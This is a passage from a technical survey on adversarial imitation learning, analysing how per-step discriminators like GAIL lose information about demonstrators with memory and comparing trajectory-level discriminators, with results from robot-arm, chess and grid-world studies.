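The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Ke and colleagues write their policies as memoryless, but the proof doesn't depend on this. The proof also works with discounting if step $t$ is picked at random with probability proportional to $\gamma^t$.

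The driver's plan is lost when Jensen's inequality is applied, because that step averages over trajectories. On the ten forks, the driver takes each of her two trajectories 512 times as often as the learner does, and she never takes the other 1,022. For each pair, these ratios average to exactly 1 over the learner's trajectories, so the pair distributions are identical. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, can be used to measure how much the averaging hides. Between the pair distributions, it is zero in every example below.

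| Demonstrator's behavior | Total variation distance between trajectories |
|---|---|
| Holds the phone throughout 1% of trips | 0.10 |
| Changes lane only after checking, half of the time | 0.50 |
| Always ends with a total reward of 1 | 0.50 |
| Glances exactly once per trip | 0.61 |
| Keeps to one of two branches | 0.998 |

When the demonstrator and the learner are both memoryless, the inequality has a partial converse. Ke and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions by the episode length $T$ times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the states that the learner visits. By the triangle inequality, that average is at most twice the distance between the pair distributions. For a ten-step episode, the distance between the trajectory distributions is therefore at most 20 times the distance between the pair distributions,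 and if the pair distributions match exactly, so do the trajectory distributions. No such factor exists for demonstrators with memory, because the pair distributions can match exactly while the trajectory distributions differ.

Choosing another divergence does not help either. Ke and colleagues studied demonstrators who sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, using learners that could not represent both choices without also steering into the middle. In small problems of this type, the best learner under the Jensen-Shannon divergence averaged the two choices, while the best learner under the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence picked one and stayed with it. At the forks, however, the coin-tossing learner matches the driver's counts exactly, so every f-divergence between the counts is zero. A learner that always goes left keeps to a plan, as the driver does, but its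 reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.69, so the objective penalizes it and not the coin-tossing learner.

### How large the loss is in random problems

Examples like these are built to make the loss large, but Lazzati and Metelli also measured it in randomly generated problems. They drew 50 small environments with two states, two actions and episodes of five steps, each with a random reward function and a demonstrator with memory. The demonstrator compressed its whole history into 16 numbers with a random matrix, then converted these into action probabilities with weights that depended on the current state. For each learning algorithm, they recorded the Wasserstein distance between the demonstrator's return distribution and the learner's.

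Two of the algorithms produce memoryless policies that may use the step number: behavior cloning, and MIMIC-MD, which also uses the known dynamics of the environment. A third, RS-BC, is behavior cloning with one more input, the reward collected so far, which means that it has to know the reward. The averages with 10,000 demonstrations were:

| Setting | Behavior cloning | MIMIC-MD | RS-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
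| Demonstrator with memory, 2 states, 5 steps | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| Memoryless demonstrator, 2 states, 5 steps | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Demonstrator with memory, 2 states, 20 steps | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.012 |
| Demonstrator with memory, 50 states, 5 steps | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

More data barely helped the memoryless learners in the first setting. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 300 to 10,000 reduced the error of behavior cloning from 0.072 to 0.068, and that of RS-BC from 0.022 to 0.005. The gap disappears when the demonstrator has no memory, which is good evidence that the demonstrator's memory causes it.

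The baselines' results bear on GAIL even though neither baseline trains a discriminator. With unlimited data, behavior cloning learns how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state at each step, which is exactly the memoryless rule of Derman and Strauch. A memoryless learner facing a perfect per-step discriminator with access to the step number would reach the same rule. The two baselines probably both stop at 0.068 for this reason. The simulation does not address how close GAIL would come to that rule with a real network and limited practice.

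The average loss of 0.068 is modest, at a little over 1% of the range of total reward in a five-step episode (0 to 5), compared with 0.5 out of 2 in the constructed example. The loss also varied a lot between problems, with a spread of ±0.058. It would probably be larger for a person who compensates for bad luck, like the trader, because that person depends on the past systematically, while these demonstrators depended on it in random ways. Memory also matters less when data are scarce. With 300 states and five actions, both versions of behavior cloning had errors of about 0.17 even after 10,000 demonstrations.

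### Adding a penalty for the worst episodes

Some variants of GAIL try to restore part of what the counts leave out by looking at the worst episodes. They use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average total cost over the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 10%. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared GAIL's learners with the demonstrators on five simulated control tasks and found that the learners' CVaR was much higher on most of them. The paper's method, risk-averse imitation learning, adds the learner's CVaR to the GAIL objective with a weight between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the task. The discriminator still scores single state-action pairs, but the new term adds up the costs within each trajectory and penalizes the worst totals.

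Lost memory cannot explain the heavy tails that Santara and colleagues found, because their demonstrators were the same trained policies that Ho and Ermon had used, which have no memory. Matching the counts perfectly would have reproduced the demonstrators' tails too, so the excess must come from imperfect training. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) warn in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a learner trained to minimize the Wasserstein distance between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's, instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, can still have a CVaR far from the demonstrator's.

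By design, the term that Santara and colleagues add does not depend on the demonstrator's attitude to risk. It pushes the learner's tail down even when the demonstrator's tail is heavy. The driver with the phone averages ten bad moves on her worst 1% of trips, while her memoryless imitator averages 1.4, and the penalty would move the imitator further from her. Lacotte and colleagues instead require the learner's CVaR to be no worse than the demonstrator's. Since the true cost is unknown, an adversary looks for the per-step cost under which the learner compares worst with the demonstrator, in its average and in its tail.

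This comparison can detect differences that don't show up in the counts. Suppose the adversary assigns a cost of 1 to a lane change and −1 to a mirror check, with no discounting. The driver's total is 0 on every drive. The memoryless learner's total is 1 on the quarter of drives in which it changes lane without a mirror check, so its worst 25% of drives average 1, while the driver's average 0. If costs are undiscounted and ignore the step number, the comparison cannot detect a difference in order alone, because two drives that contain the same state-action pairs in a different order have the same total.

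Detecting the difference does not let the learner remove it, because Santara et al. and Lacotte et al. both define their learners as memoryless. In the lane-change example, a memoryless learner can rule out unchecked lane changes only by checking the mirror on every drive or by never changing lane, and the driver does neither. In the navigation example, the driver glances once on each of her worst 10% of trips, while the learner averages 2.8 glances on its worst 10%. A memoryless learner without the step number can lower that average to 1 only by glancing with probability 0.01 per step, a tenth as often as she does. Lazzati and Metelli point out more generally that the best policy under a tail constraint usually has to use the past, even when the reward is known, and that matching one CVaR level captures only a small part of how a person handles risk.

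## How strongly do human demonstrations depend on memory, plans and hidden state?

People's actions can depend on the past for several reasons. In each case, the recorded state lacks a variable that influences the person.

| Cause | Example | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier events | A driver changes lane only if she has checked her mirror | Time since the last check |
| A plan | She turns left at every fork because she is going to work | Destination |
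| Information the record lacks | A passenger asks her to slow down | The request |
| Risk attitude | A trader opens in the afternoon only after a poor morning | Profit so far |
| Fatigue or drift | She checks her mirror less often in the third hour | Time at the wheel |
| Pooling of several people | Some drivers overtake trucks and others stay behind them | Who is driving |

Each of these people would be memoryless if the state included the missing variable. How well the history can replace that variable depends on the case. If the record logs mirror checks, the history gives the exact time since the last one. The history provides some evidence about the destination but doesn't determine it, and at the first fork it provides none. A passenger's request may leave no trace in the record until the driver acts on it.

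If a demonstrator's drift depends only on elapsed time, adding the step number to the state accounts for it. Drift between recording sessions is more like pooling demonstrations from different people, since one person who drives differently in June and December resembles two drivers.

For risk attitude, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy needs only one extra number to match the demonstrator's distribution of total reward: the reward accumulated so far, which RS-BC also uses. The match is exact if the policy takes each action as often as the demonstrator does on average, given this number, the state and the step, though the order of its actions may differ. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, so they also round each reward to a multiple of $\theta$. This adds at most $H\theta$ to the Wasserstein distance for an episode of $H$ steps, or 0.05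 for five steps and $\theta = 0.01$.

Memory, plans and differences between people can all affect behavior in one task. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) describes people who must visit several landmarks in any order, where the recorded state is only the person's location. Someone standing between two landmarks may walk to the left one because she has already visited the right one, or because she planned to go left first. Another person may prefer the opposite order. Adding a list of visited landmarks to the state would remove the need for memory, but not the effect of plans or the differences between people.

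### Two memoryless drivers can look like one with memory

Suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of trips by two drivers, who meet slow trucks one after another. The recorded state is the same at each truck. One driver overtakes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, whatever happened at earlier trucks. The dataset does not name the driver. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities:

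| Earlier trucks on the trip | Chance that the hasty driver is driving | Chance of overtaking the next truck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Overtook one | 90% | 82% |
| Stayed behind one | 10% | 18% |
| Overtook two | 98.8% | 89% |
| Overtook one, stayed behind one | 50% | 50% |

If a researcher treats the two drivers' trips as one person's, the chance of overtaking a truck appears to rise from 50% to 82% when the driver has overtaken the previous one. Neither driver's behavior changes during a trip, although the combined data look like one driver losing patience. If the dataset identified the driver, knowing what happened with earlier trucks would not improve the prediction of whether that driver overtakes the next one.

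A memoryless learner that matches the pooled data overtakes each truck with probability 0.5. Over ten trucks, it overtakes exactly five on 24.6% of trips, while each real driver does so on 0.15% of trips, so the learner behaves like neither driver. Adding a driver label to the state would solve this problem, but it would not help if a single driver became less patient after each truck.

### Measuring dependence on the past

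The most direct test fits two models of the next action, one that receives the current state and one that receives the history, and compares them on data that neither model trained on. The gain in held-out log-likelihood is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_t \mid h_t) - \log p(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

If both models give the true probabilities, $G$ is the *conditional mutual information* between the action and the history given the state. It is zero exactly when the history doesn't help predict the action once the state is known. In the truck example, $G$ is 0 at the first truck, 0.22 at the second and 0.28 at the third (in natural-log units), and it approaches 0.37, the gain from knowing the driver's identity. In general, if the past matters only as evidence about a missing variable, the gain from the history is at most the gain from knowing the variable itself.

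Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of actions that match the model's top guess. Accuracy can miss a dependence on history. Suppose a driver keeps her lane with probability 0.95 after one kind of history and 0.55 after another, and both are equally common. Keeping the lane is the best guess in both cases, so accuracy is 75% with or without the history, but knowing the history improves the average log-likelihood by 0.12 nats. Robotics studies often report task success, which also depends on how the learner's errors accumulate while it acts.

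None of these measures identifies the cause. Data pooled from two drivers and data from one driver with a habit can give exactly the same $G$. With real models, the gain may also come from poor fitting rather than from the person. If the memoryless model fits badly, the past can help estimate something that the current state already contains, which makes the measured gain too large. If the model with history overfits, the measured gain can be negative even though the person depends on the past.

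### People steering robot arms

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared memoryless and recurrent behavior cloning on five simulated tasks. A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. In Lift, a robot arm picks up a cube, in Can it moves a soda can to a bin, and in Square it puts a nut on a rod. In Transport, one arm hands a hammer to another, and in Tool Hang, one arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it.

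One experienced operator, controlling the arms remotely, recorded 200 demonstrations per task. Six operators of varying skill recorded another 300 for every task except Tool Hang. A reinforcement learning agent generated additional data for Lift and Can, the only tasks it could learn. Mandlekar and colleagues ran each saved version of a learner 50 times and averaged the best success rates of three training runs. One variant of each learner received exact object positions, and another received camera images.

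| Task and demonstrator | Memoryless, positions | Recurrent, positions | Memoryless, images | Recurrent, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65.3% | 70.7% | – | – |
| Can, machine | 64.7% | 68.7% | – | – |
| Can, one person | 95.3% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Square, one person | 78.7% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Transport, one person | 17.3% | 71.3% | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Tool Hang, one person | 29.3% | 19.3% | 20.0% | 67.3% |
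| Can, six people | 86.0% | 100% | 85.3% | 96.0% |
| Square, six people | 52.7% | 78.0% | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Transport, six people | 11.3% | 65.3% | 18.7% | 42.0% |

On human demonstrations of Lift, every version succeeded 100% of the time. Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that the observation history is crucial. They suggest that people act on more than the current observation, possibly influenced by the control device, their own past actions and earlier events in the episode.

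The results are weaker evidence of a difference between people and machines. Only the Can task allows a comparison. The recurrent network gained 4.7 points there on one person's data and 4.0 on the machine's, and neither gain is much larger than the variation between training runs. The large gains come from tasks without machine data. The machine data also mix trajectories from many stages of the agent's training, so they would look history-dependent even if the agent was memoryless at every stage.

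Pooling could also explain part of the gains on human data. With positions as input, the recurrent network's gain rose from 5 points with one operator to 25 with six on Square, and from 5 to 14 on Can. But the six operators also included beginners. Mandlekar and colleagues split them by skill into three pairs, with 100 demonstrations per pair. On Square, the recurrent network gained 17 points on the least experienced pair's data, 18 on the middle pair's and 7 on the best pair's. On Can, it gained 35, 23 and 16. Less skilled operators may depend more on the past or differ more from each other, but we can't tell which from these figures.

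The gain depends strongly on the learner. The position and image versions use the same demonstrations, so the operator's dependence on the past is the same in both. Yet for the single operator, the gain on Transport was 54 points with positions and 17 with images, while on Tool Hang it was −10 with positions and +47 with images.

### Human and synthetic demonstrations in adversarial imitation

Mandlekar and colleagues did not use a discriminator. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings of adversarial imitation. They compared human and synthetic demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand.

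The best settings depended on whether the demonstrations were synthetic or human. The discriminator worked better with both states and actions as input on synthetic data, but with states alone on human data. Smaller discriminators and stronger regularization, which limits how closely the discriminator can fit its training data, also worked better with human data. The original GAIL reward was best for human data, while the reward from AIRL, a later variant, was best for synthetic data. AIRL's reward corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite if the learner visits a state that the demonstrator never visits, whereas GAIL's divergence stays finite. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded penalty helps when the learner cannot match the demonstrator exactly.

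They give several reasons why people are harder to match. One is that a person may pause to think, so in the same recorded state she usually does nothing and occasionally acts. Another is that a person's policy may not be exactly Markov. A memoryless policy can reproduce a pause if the person is equally likely to finish thinking at every step, so a pause alone does not imply memory. But if she always waits exactly 20 steps, a memoryless learner's pauses vary widely in length, as episodes do under the stopping policy's projection.

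Other differences have nothing to do with memory. The people decided when they had finished, so their demonstrations varied in length and some exceeded 200 steps, while the learner's episodes all lasted exactly 200. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why actions were unhelpful to the discriminator, since the learner has to make similar movements at a different speed. They also suspect that some hammer demonstrations failed. The study shows that settings tuned on synthetic data can be wrong for human data, but not that memory is responsible. Orsini and colleagues consider two tasks too few for general conclusions. They also used only every twentieth state-action pair from 11 demonstrations per task, so the data contain no direct evidence of how one step affects the next.

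### Chess, where the board is visible

Chess reduces the problem of hidden state. Both players see the whole board, and the full state also includes whose turn it is, which special moves are still legal, and the counts that decide some draws. The best move depends only on these facts, so if earlier moves help predict what a person plays, this is probably because they reveal something about the person.

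McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained neural networks called Maia to predict the moves of players on the website Lichess, with a separate network for each of nine skill ranges. They gave the networks the game history to improve the predictions. Their tests left out the first ten moves of each game (five by each player) because players often memorize openings. The tests also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the player's clock, because these can be close to random.

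*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much move history helps the successor model Maia-3 match human moves. On 884,049 positions, a small version that received only the current board and the players' ratings matched 54.0% of moves. Adding the previous seven boards raised this to 55.4%, and adding the previous 31 raised it no further. The gain of 1.4 points is reliable, with a margin of error of 0.1 points, but small. It is slightly less than the 1.7 points gained by making the network 16 times larger. The gain from history decreased steadily as players' ratings rose.

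Some of the benefit of including earlier boards may come from restoring missing state. Maia-3's board input contains only the pieces, so it omits the right to castle (a joint move of king and rook) and the right to capture *en passant*, which a player has only immediately after an opponent's pawn advances two squares. Earlier boards can show whether these rights exist. They also show the opponent's last move, to which a weak player may react directly, and they give clues about who is playing. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that identified individual players from a few of their games. The ratings in Maia-3's input therefore separate players by skill but still group together players with different styles.

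Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a much larger effect. Otter predicts moves in games that last roughly 8 to 25 minutes, and its test set contains 1.1 million positions, spread equally over 11 rating ranges:

| Input | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Board and ratings | 47.61% |
| Board, ratings and last 20 moves | 52.85% |
| Board, ratings, last 20 moves, clock and time format | 55.23% |

Tarun Kumar S goes too far in concluding that the main limitation of models based on the current position is their assumption that the past doesn't matter. The board-only version of Otter is a weak baseline. Maia-2, an earlier model without history, has a published accuracy of 53.25%, which is higher than Otter's with the last 20 moves, although the two test sets differ. The 5-point gain from history is also almost the same in every rating range, whereas Monroe and colleagues found that the gain shrinks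 as players improve.

Otter's results in the opening are another reason for doubt. In the first ten moves, the full model beats the board-only version by 12.6 points, even though one can usually tell from the board which moves the players have made, apart from their order. Otter's board input also includes castling and *en passant* rights, so a lack of that information cannot explain the gain. A poorly fitted board-only baseline probably explains much of it.

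The clock results are better evidence that people have information missing from a record of moves. Adding the clock and time format to a model that already had the move history improved accuracy by 2.4 points, with gains between 2.1 and 2.5 in every rating range. A move history, however long, does not directly record how many seconds the player has left.

Both chess studies found that the older part of the game history adds little. Cutting Otter's history from 20 moves to 5 at test time reduced its accuracy by only 1.2 points, and Maia-3 gained nothing measurable from boards before the last seven.

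### Could a richer record make people memoryless?

If a few variables account for most of the dependence, engineers could record them and keep a per-step discriminator. In the three-step drive, it would be enough to add one bit to the state, recording whether the driver has just checked her mirror. The row for lane changes then splits in two. The driver has a discounted count of 0.45 for changing lane after a check and 0 for changing without one. A learner that ignores the check has 0.225 for each, so the discriminator can now tell the learner from the driver. The learner must receive the bit too, or it cannot correct its behavior.

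Some evidence supports treating demonstrators as memoryless once the state is rich enough. Judging only by Maia-3's accuracy, chess players seem nearly memoryless once the model's input includes the last few boards. On the Can task, a recurrent network gained less than one point over a memoryless one when both learned from images of a single skilled operator's demonstrations. In principle, a rich enough state always exists, because the state can be defined as the whole history.

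Extra inputs can make a learner worse. Mandlekar and colleagues gave their recurrent learner the speed of the robot's hand in one test, and the positions and speeds of its joints in another. These additions cut the success rate by a relative 49% to 88% when the learner received object positions, and by 2% to 29% when it received images. They suspect that the learner overfitted to information the tasks did not require. The added variables do not explain why the operators depended on the past, but engineers usually don't know in advance which variables do.

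Some variables are also much easier to record than others. A chess server already stores the clock, a dataset can include a label for each driver, and a gaze tracker can detect mirror checks. Intentions are harder to record because, as Seo and Unhelkar point out, sensors cannot readily measure them and collecting labels for them takes a lot of work. Their method therefore infers intent from the person's behavior. A driver's navigation system might record her destination, but usually not her reason for hurrying.

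## What changes when the discriminator judges the whole trajectory?

A trajectory-level discriminator gives one score, $D(\tau)$, to a complete trajectory $\tau$. Let $p_E(\tau)$ be the probability that the demonstrator produces $\tau$, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the learner does. The game is the same as in GAIL, with trajectories in place of state-action pairs. The learner minimizes, and the discriminator maximizes,

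$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\log D(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(\tau)\big)\big]$$

If $D$ can be any function of the trajectory, the maximization again splits into a separate problem for each input, and the best score is

$$D^*(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\pi(\tau) + p_E(\tau)}$$

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) gives this formula for imitation learning with the labels reversed. At $D^*$ the objective is, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions of trajectories. It reaches its minimum only when the learner produces every trajectory exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

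In the three-step drive, the memoryless learner that uses the step number matches the driver's counts at every step, so a per-step discriminator scores it at one half throughout. The best trajectory-level discriminator scores its drives like this:

| First step, second step | Driver | Learner | $D^*$ | Cost $\log D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check mirror, change lane | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
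| Check mirror, keep lane | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep lane, change lane | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep lane, keep lane | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The two kinds of drive that the driver never produces now have the highest possible cost. The objective is −0.95, compared with −1.39 for a perfect copy. Of the policies that match the driver's counts, only the one that always checks before changing lane reaches the minimum.

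### The environment cancels out

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the environment's responses:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The demonstrator's trajectory has the same starting probability and the same dynamics, so both disappear when we divide one probability by the other. Taking logarithms gives

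$$\log \frac{1 - D^*(\tau)}{D^*(\tau)} = \log \frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_\pi(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_E(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Finn and colleagues note the same cancellation in a footnote about random environments. The single score is therefore a sum over steps, and each term is the log of the ratio between the demonstrator's and the learner's probabilities of taking that action after that history. In the three-step drive, the first step always adds zero. After a mirror check, changing lane adds $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$, and keeping the lane adds minus infinity because the driver never keeps the lane after checking. At the ten identical forks, the first turn adds zero, and each later turn in the same direction adds 0.69. A consistent trip totals 6.24, which is $\log 512$, because the driver makes consistent trips 512 times as often as the learner.

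The formula doesn't require the demonstrator's reasons to be in the record. If the driver has a destination in mind, $\pi_E(a_t \mid h_t)$ is her action probability averaged over the destinations that fit the trip so far, and a learner that matches this average produces each trip as often as she does. But the cancellation fails, like the proof for visit counts, when she acts on facts about the road that the sensors miss. The ratio then keeps some terms for the environment's responses, which the learner cannot bring to zero.

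### A memoryless learner may get worse

Giving the discriminator the whole trajectory does not give the learner a memory. In the three-step drive, a learner without memory cannot make its lane change depend on the mirror check, so it cannot copy the driver exactly. It could toss coins, like the learner in the table, or it could never check the mirror and never change lane. Both policies have exactly the same Jensen-Shannon divergence from the driver's trajectories, 0.216, so the trajectory-level objective does not distinguish between them.

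A per-step discriminator would give a much better score to the coin-tossing learner, which changes lane as often as the driver. Under the trajectory-level objective, a memoryless learner can therefore lose the guarantee on averages that counting visits provided, without learning her rule. To do so, it needs some form of memory, such as a recurrent network.

### A trajectory score can still be a sum of step costs

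A discriminator can receive the whole trajectory and still ignore how its steps fit together. Finn and colleagues studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the cost that a demonstrator seems to be minimizing. In the maximum entropy version, the demonstrator produces a trajectory with probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(-\sum_t c_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

where $c_\theta$ is the learned cost of one state-action pair and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their discriminator uses $p_\theta(\tau)$ in place of the unknown $p_E(\tau)$ and fills in the learner's own probability, which the algorithm can calculate. Only the cost has to be learned. The best cost then doesn't depend on the current learner, and they suggest that this may make training much more stable.

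But the cost is a sum over single state-action pairs, which limits what it can represent. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the gradient used to fit such a model. The gradient depends on the demonstrations only through the probability of each state-action pair at each step, so fitting stops once the model matches those probabilities. For the three-step drive, even with a cost that may depend on the step number, the fitted model gives each of the four kinds of drive a probability of 0.25, just as the coin-tossing learner does. To penalize an unchecked lane change, the discriminator needs a score that doesn't break into separate costs for each pair, such as the output of a recurrent network that processes the drive in order.

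### One label and one reward per episode

Scoring the whole trajectory also makes training harder. With 50 recorded drives of 1,000 steps each, a per-step discriminator trains on 50,000 demonstrated pairs, while a trajectory-level discriminator trains on 50 trajectories. Neighboring steps resemble each other, so the 50,000 pairs contain less information than 50,000 independent examples, but the gap is still large. A network with enough capacity can classify 50 drives correctly by memorizing an incidental detail of each one, such as the car's exact starting speed. The learner then gets a reward for reproducing those details.

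The learner's side has a related problem. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if good outcomes follow it. With one reward $R(\tau)$ at the end of the episode, the simplest estimate of how to change the policy is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Every action in the episode has the same multiplier, so an unchecked lane change at step 400 gets no more blame than the 999 ordinary actions around it. Working out which action caused the low score is the *credit assignment* problem, and the learner can solve it only by comparing many episodes.

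Suppose one bad action lowers the score by 1, and every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the learner received a separate score for that step, it would need about eight examples with the bad action and eight without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. If it receives only the sum over 1,000 steps, it needs about 8,000 episodes of each kind. Methods that estimate the expected final score from each point in the episode can reduce this number, but they have to learn those estimates from the same end-of-episode rewards.

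Small differences also add up along a trajectory, which makes the learner too easy to tell from the demonstrator. If their action probabilities differ by 0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler divergence per step, the total over 1,000 steps is 10 nats. A typical trajectory from the learner is then about 22,000 times more likely under the learner than under the demonstrator, and the best discriminator gives it a score of 0.99995. GAIL's cost, $\log D$, is within 0.0001 of zero for nearly everything the learner does, so it hardly distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. Finn and colleagues avoid this with a different reward, $\log(1-D) - \log D$ in the convention used here, which at the optimum equals the log-ratio above and keeps changing when $D$ is close to 1.

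### Why adversarial inverse reinforcement learning moved to single pairs

Finn and colleagues reported no experiments, but Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory form as GAN-GCL. They compared it with two methods that score single steps, GAIL and their own adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Each method received 50 demonstrations and the same amount of practice. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

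| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories (GAN-GCL) | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Single pairs (GAIL) | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| Single steps (AIRL) | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On Swimmer, the trajectory form did about as well as random actions, which scored −11.5. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to the high variance of estimates over whole trajectories and to a discriminator that overfits easily. Their remedy was to use the same kind of discriminator on one state-action pair at a time:

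$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-f_\theta(s,a)}}$$

Here a high score indicates the demonstrator, and at the optimum $f_\theta(s,a)$ equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. The per-step form replaces the history with the current state, which loses nothing if the demonstrator has no memory. Fu and colleagues' demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true reward, as in Ho and Ermon's experiments, so there was no hidden structure for the trajectory form to detect. The experiment is good evidence of the trajectory form's disadvantages, but it could not have shown any benefit.

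*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Jeon and colleagues, 2020) keeps the trajectory form and removes the reinforcement learning step. It builds the discriminator from two policies, the learner's previous policy and a new one being trained. Because the dynamics cancel, the score depends only on the two policies' action probabilities. Training the discriminator to classify trajectories pushes the new policy toward the demonstrator's, and the new policy then becomes the learner. The classifier's gradient reaches each action probability directly, so there is no end-of-episode reward to divide among the steps. In principle, a policy with memory trained this way would recover the driver's rule. However, the discriminator still trains on one label per trajectory, and the method also works on shorter pieces, down to single transitions.

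### A recurrent discriminator that rewards only the last step

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) tests a discriminator that reads the whole trajectory in tasks where it needs to. The tasks come from BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it and follows written instructions. In GoToLocal, the agent goes to a named object. In PickupLoc, it picks up an object described by its position relative to where the agent started. In PutNextLocal, it moves one object next to another, and an instruction to put the ball next to the key is not satisfied by putting the key next to the ball. The last observation doesn't show which object moved, so the discriminator needs memory to judge the episode, as it does to tell whether the driver checked her mirror.

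Both the learner and the discriminator were recurrent networks. The discriminator read the instruction and the full trajectory, and the learner received a reward only at the last step. Żołna and colleagues chose this because the discriminator trained only on complete trajectories, so its scores for unfinished ones would be unreliable. They also wanted to avoid *survival bias*, in which a learner that gets a positive reward at every step gains by making the episode longer, whether or not it imitates well.

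They then trained a second version on both complete and incomplete trajectories. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent followed the instruction.

| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Recurrent discriminator, complete trajectories | 98.7 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent discriminator, complete and incomplete trajectories | 93.6 | 95.3 | 85.0 |

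Adding incomplete trajectories lowered success on all three tasks. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the beginning of a demonstration is hard to distinguish from a failed attempt, so training the discriminator to accept beginnings also teaches it to accept failures. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Success dropped more on GoToLocal, where the discriminator needs no memory (5.1 points), than on PickupLoc, where it needs memory (2.9 points).

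The version trained on complete trajectories still did worse than behavior cloning. Each task had between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations, the smallest number with which behavior cloning solved it. With one sixty-fourth as many, behavior cloning reached 67.3%, 65.2% and 26.8% on the three tasks, and the adversarial learner reached 52.3%, 60.4% and 26.9%.

Żołna and colleagues traced much of the problem to the learner's successful episodes. As the learner improves, more of its episodes follow the instruction, but the discriminator is still trained to label them as the learner's, so it comes to rely on irrelevant details that distinguish them from demonstrations. Removing these episodes from the discriminator's training data raised success to 99.7%, 99.5% and 97.4%, but required knowing which episodes had succeeded. Their other method doesn't need this knowledge. It pairs the learner's trajectories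 with the wrong instruction before using them as negative examples, and adds a second discriminator that detects whether an episode is finished. With one sixty-fourth of the demonstrations, it reached 98.9%, 96.5% and 98.2%.

This fix changes what the learner imitates. A perfect discriminator does not need it, because its score for a successful trajectory depends on whether the learner produces that trajectory more often than the demonstrator does. With the fix, the discriminator mainly judges whether the trajectory fits the instruction. That is useful for building an agent that follows instructions, but the discriminator would put less weight on whether the agent follows them the way the demonstrator does. Żołna and colleagues measured only success.

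### Scoring whole texts

Text generation has used sequence-level discriminators for a decade. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, trained a program that writes one token (a word or symbol) at a time against a discriminator that judges complete sequences. To reward the intermediate steps, they used *rollouts*. From each unfinished text, the generator writes several random completions, the discriminator scores them, and the average becomes the reward for the latest token. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) writes this as

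$$R_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim G(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})}\big[D(y)\big]$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the text up to and including that token, $G$ is the generator, and $D$ is high for real text.

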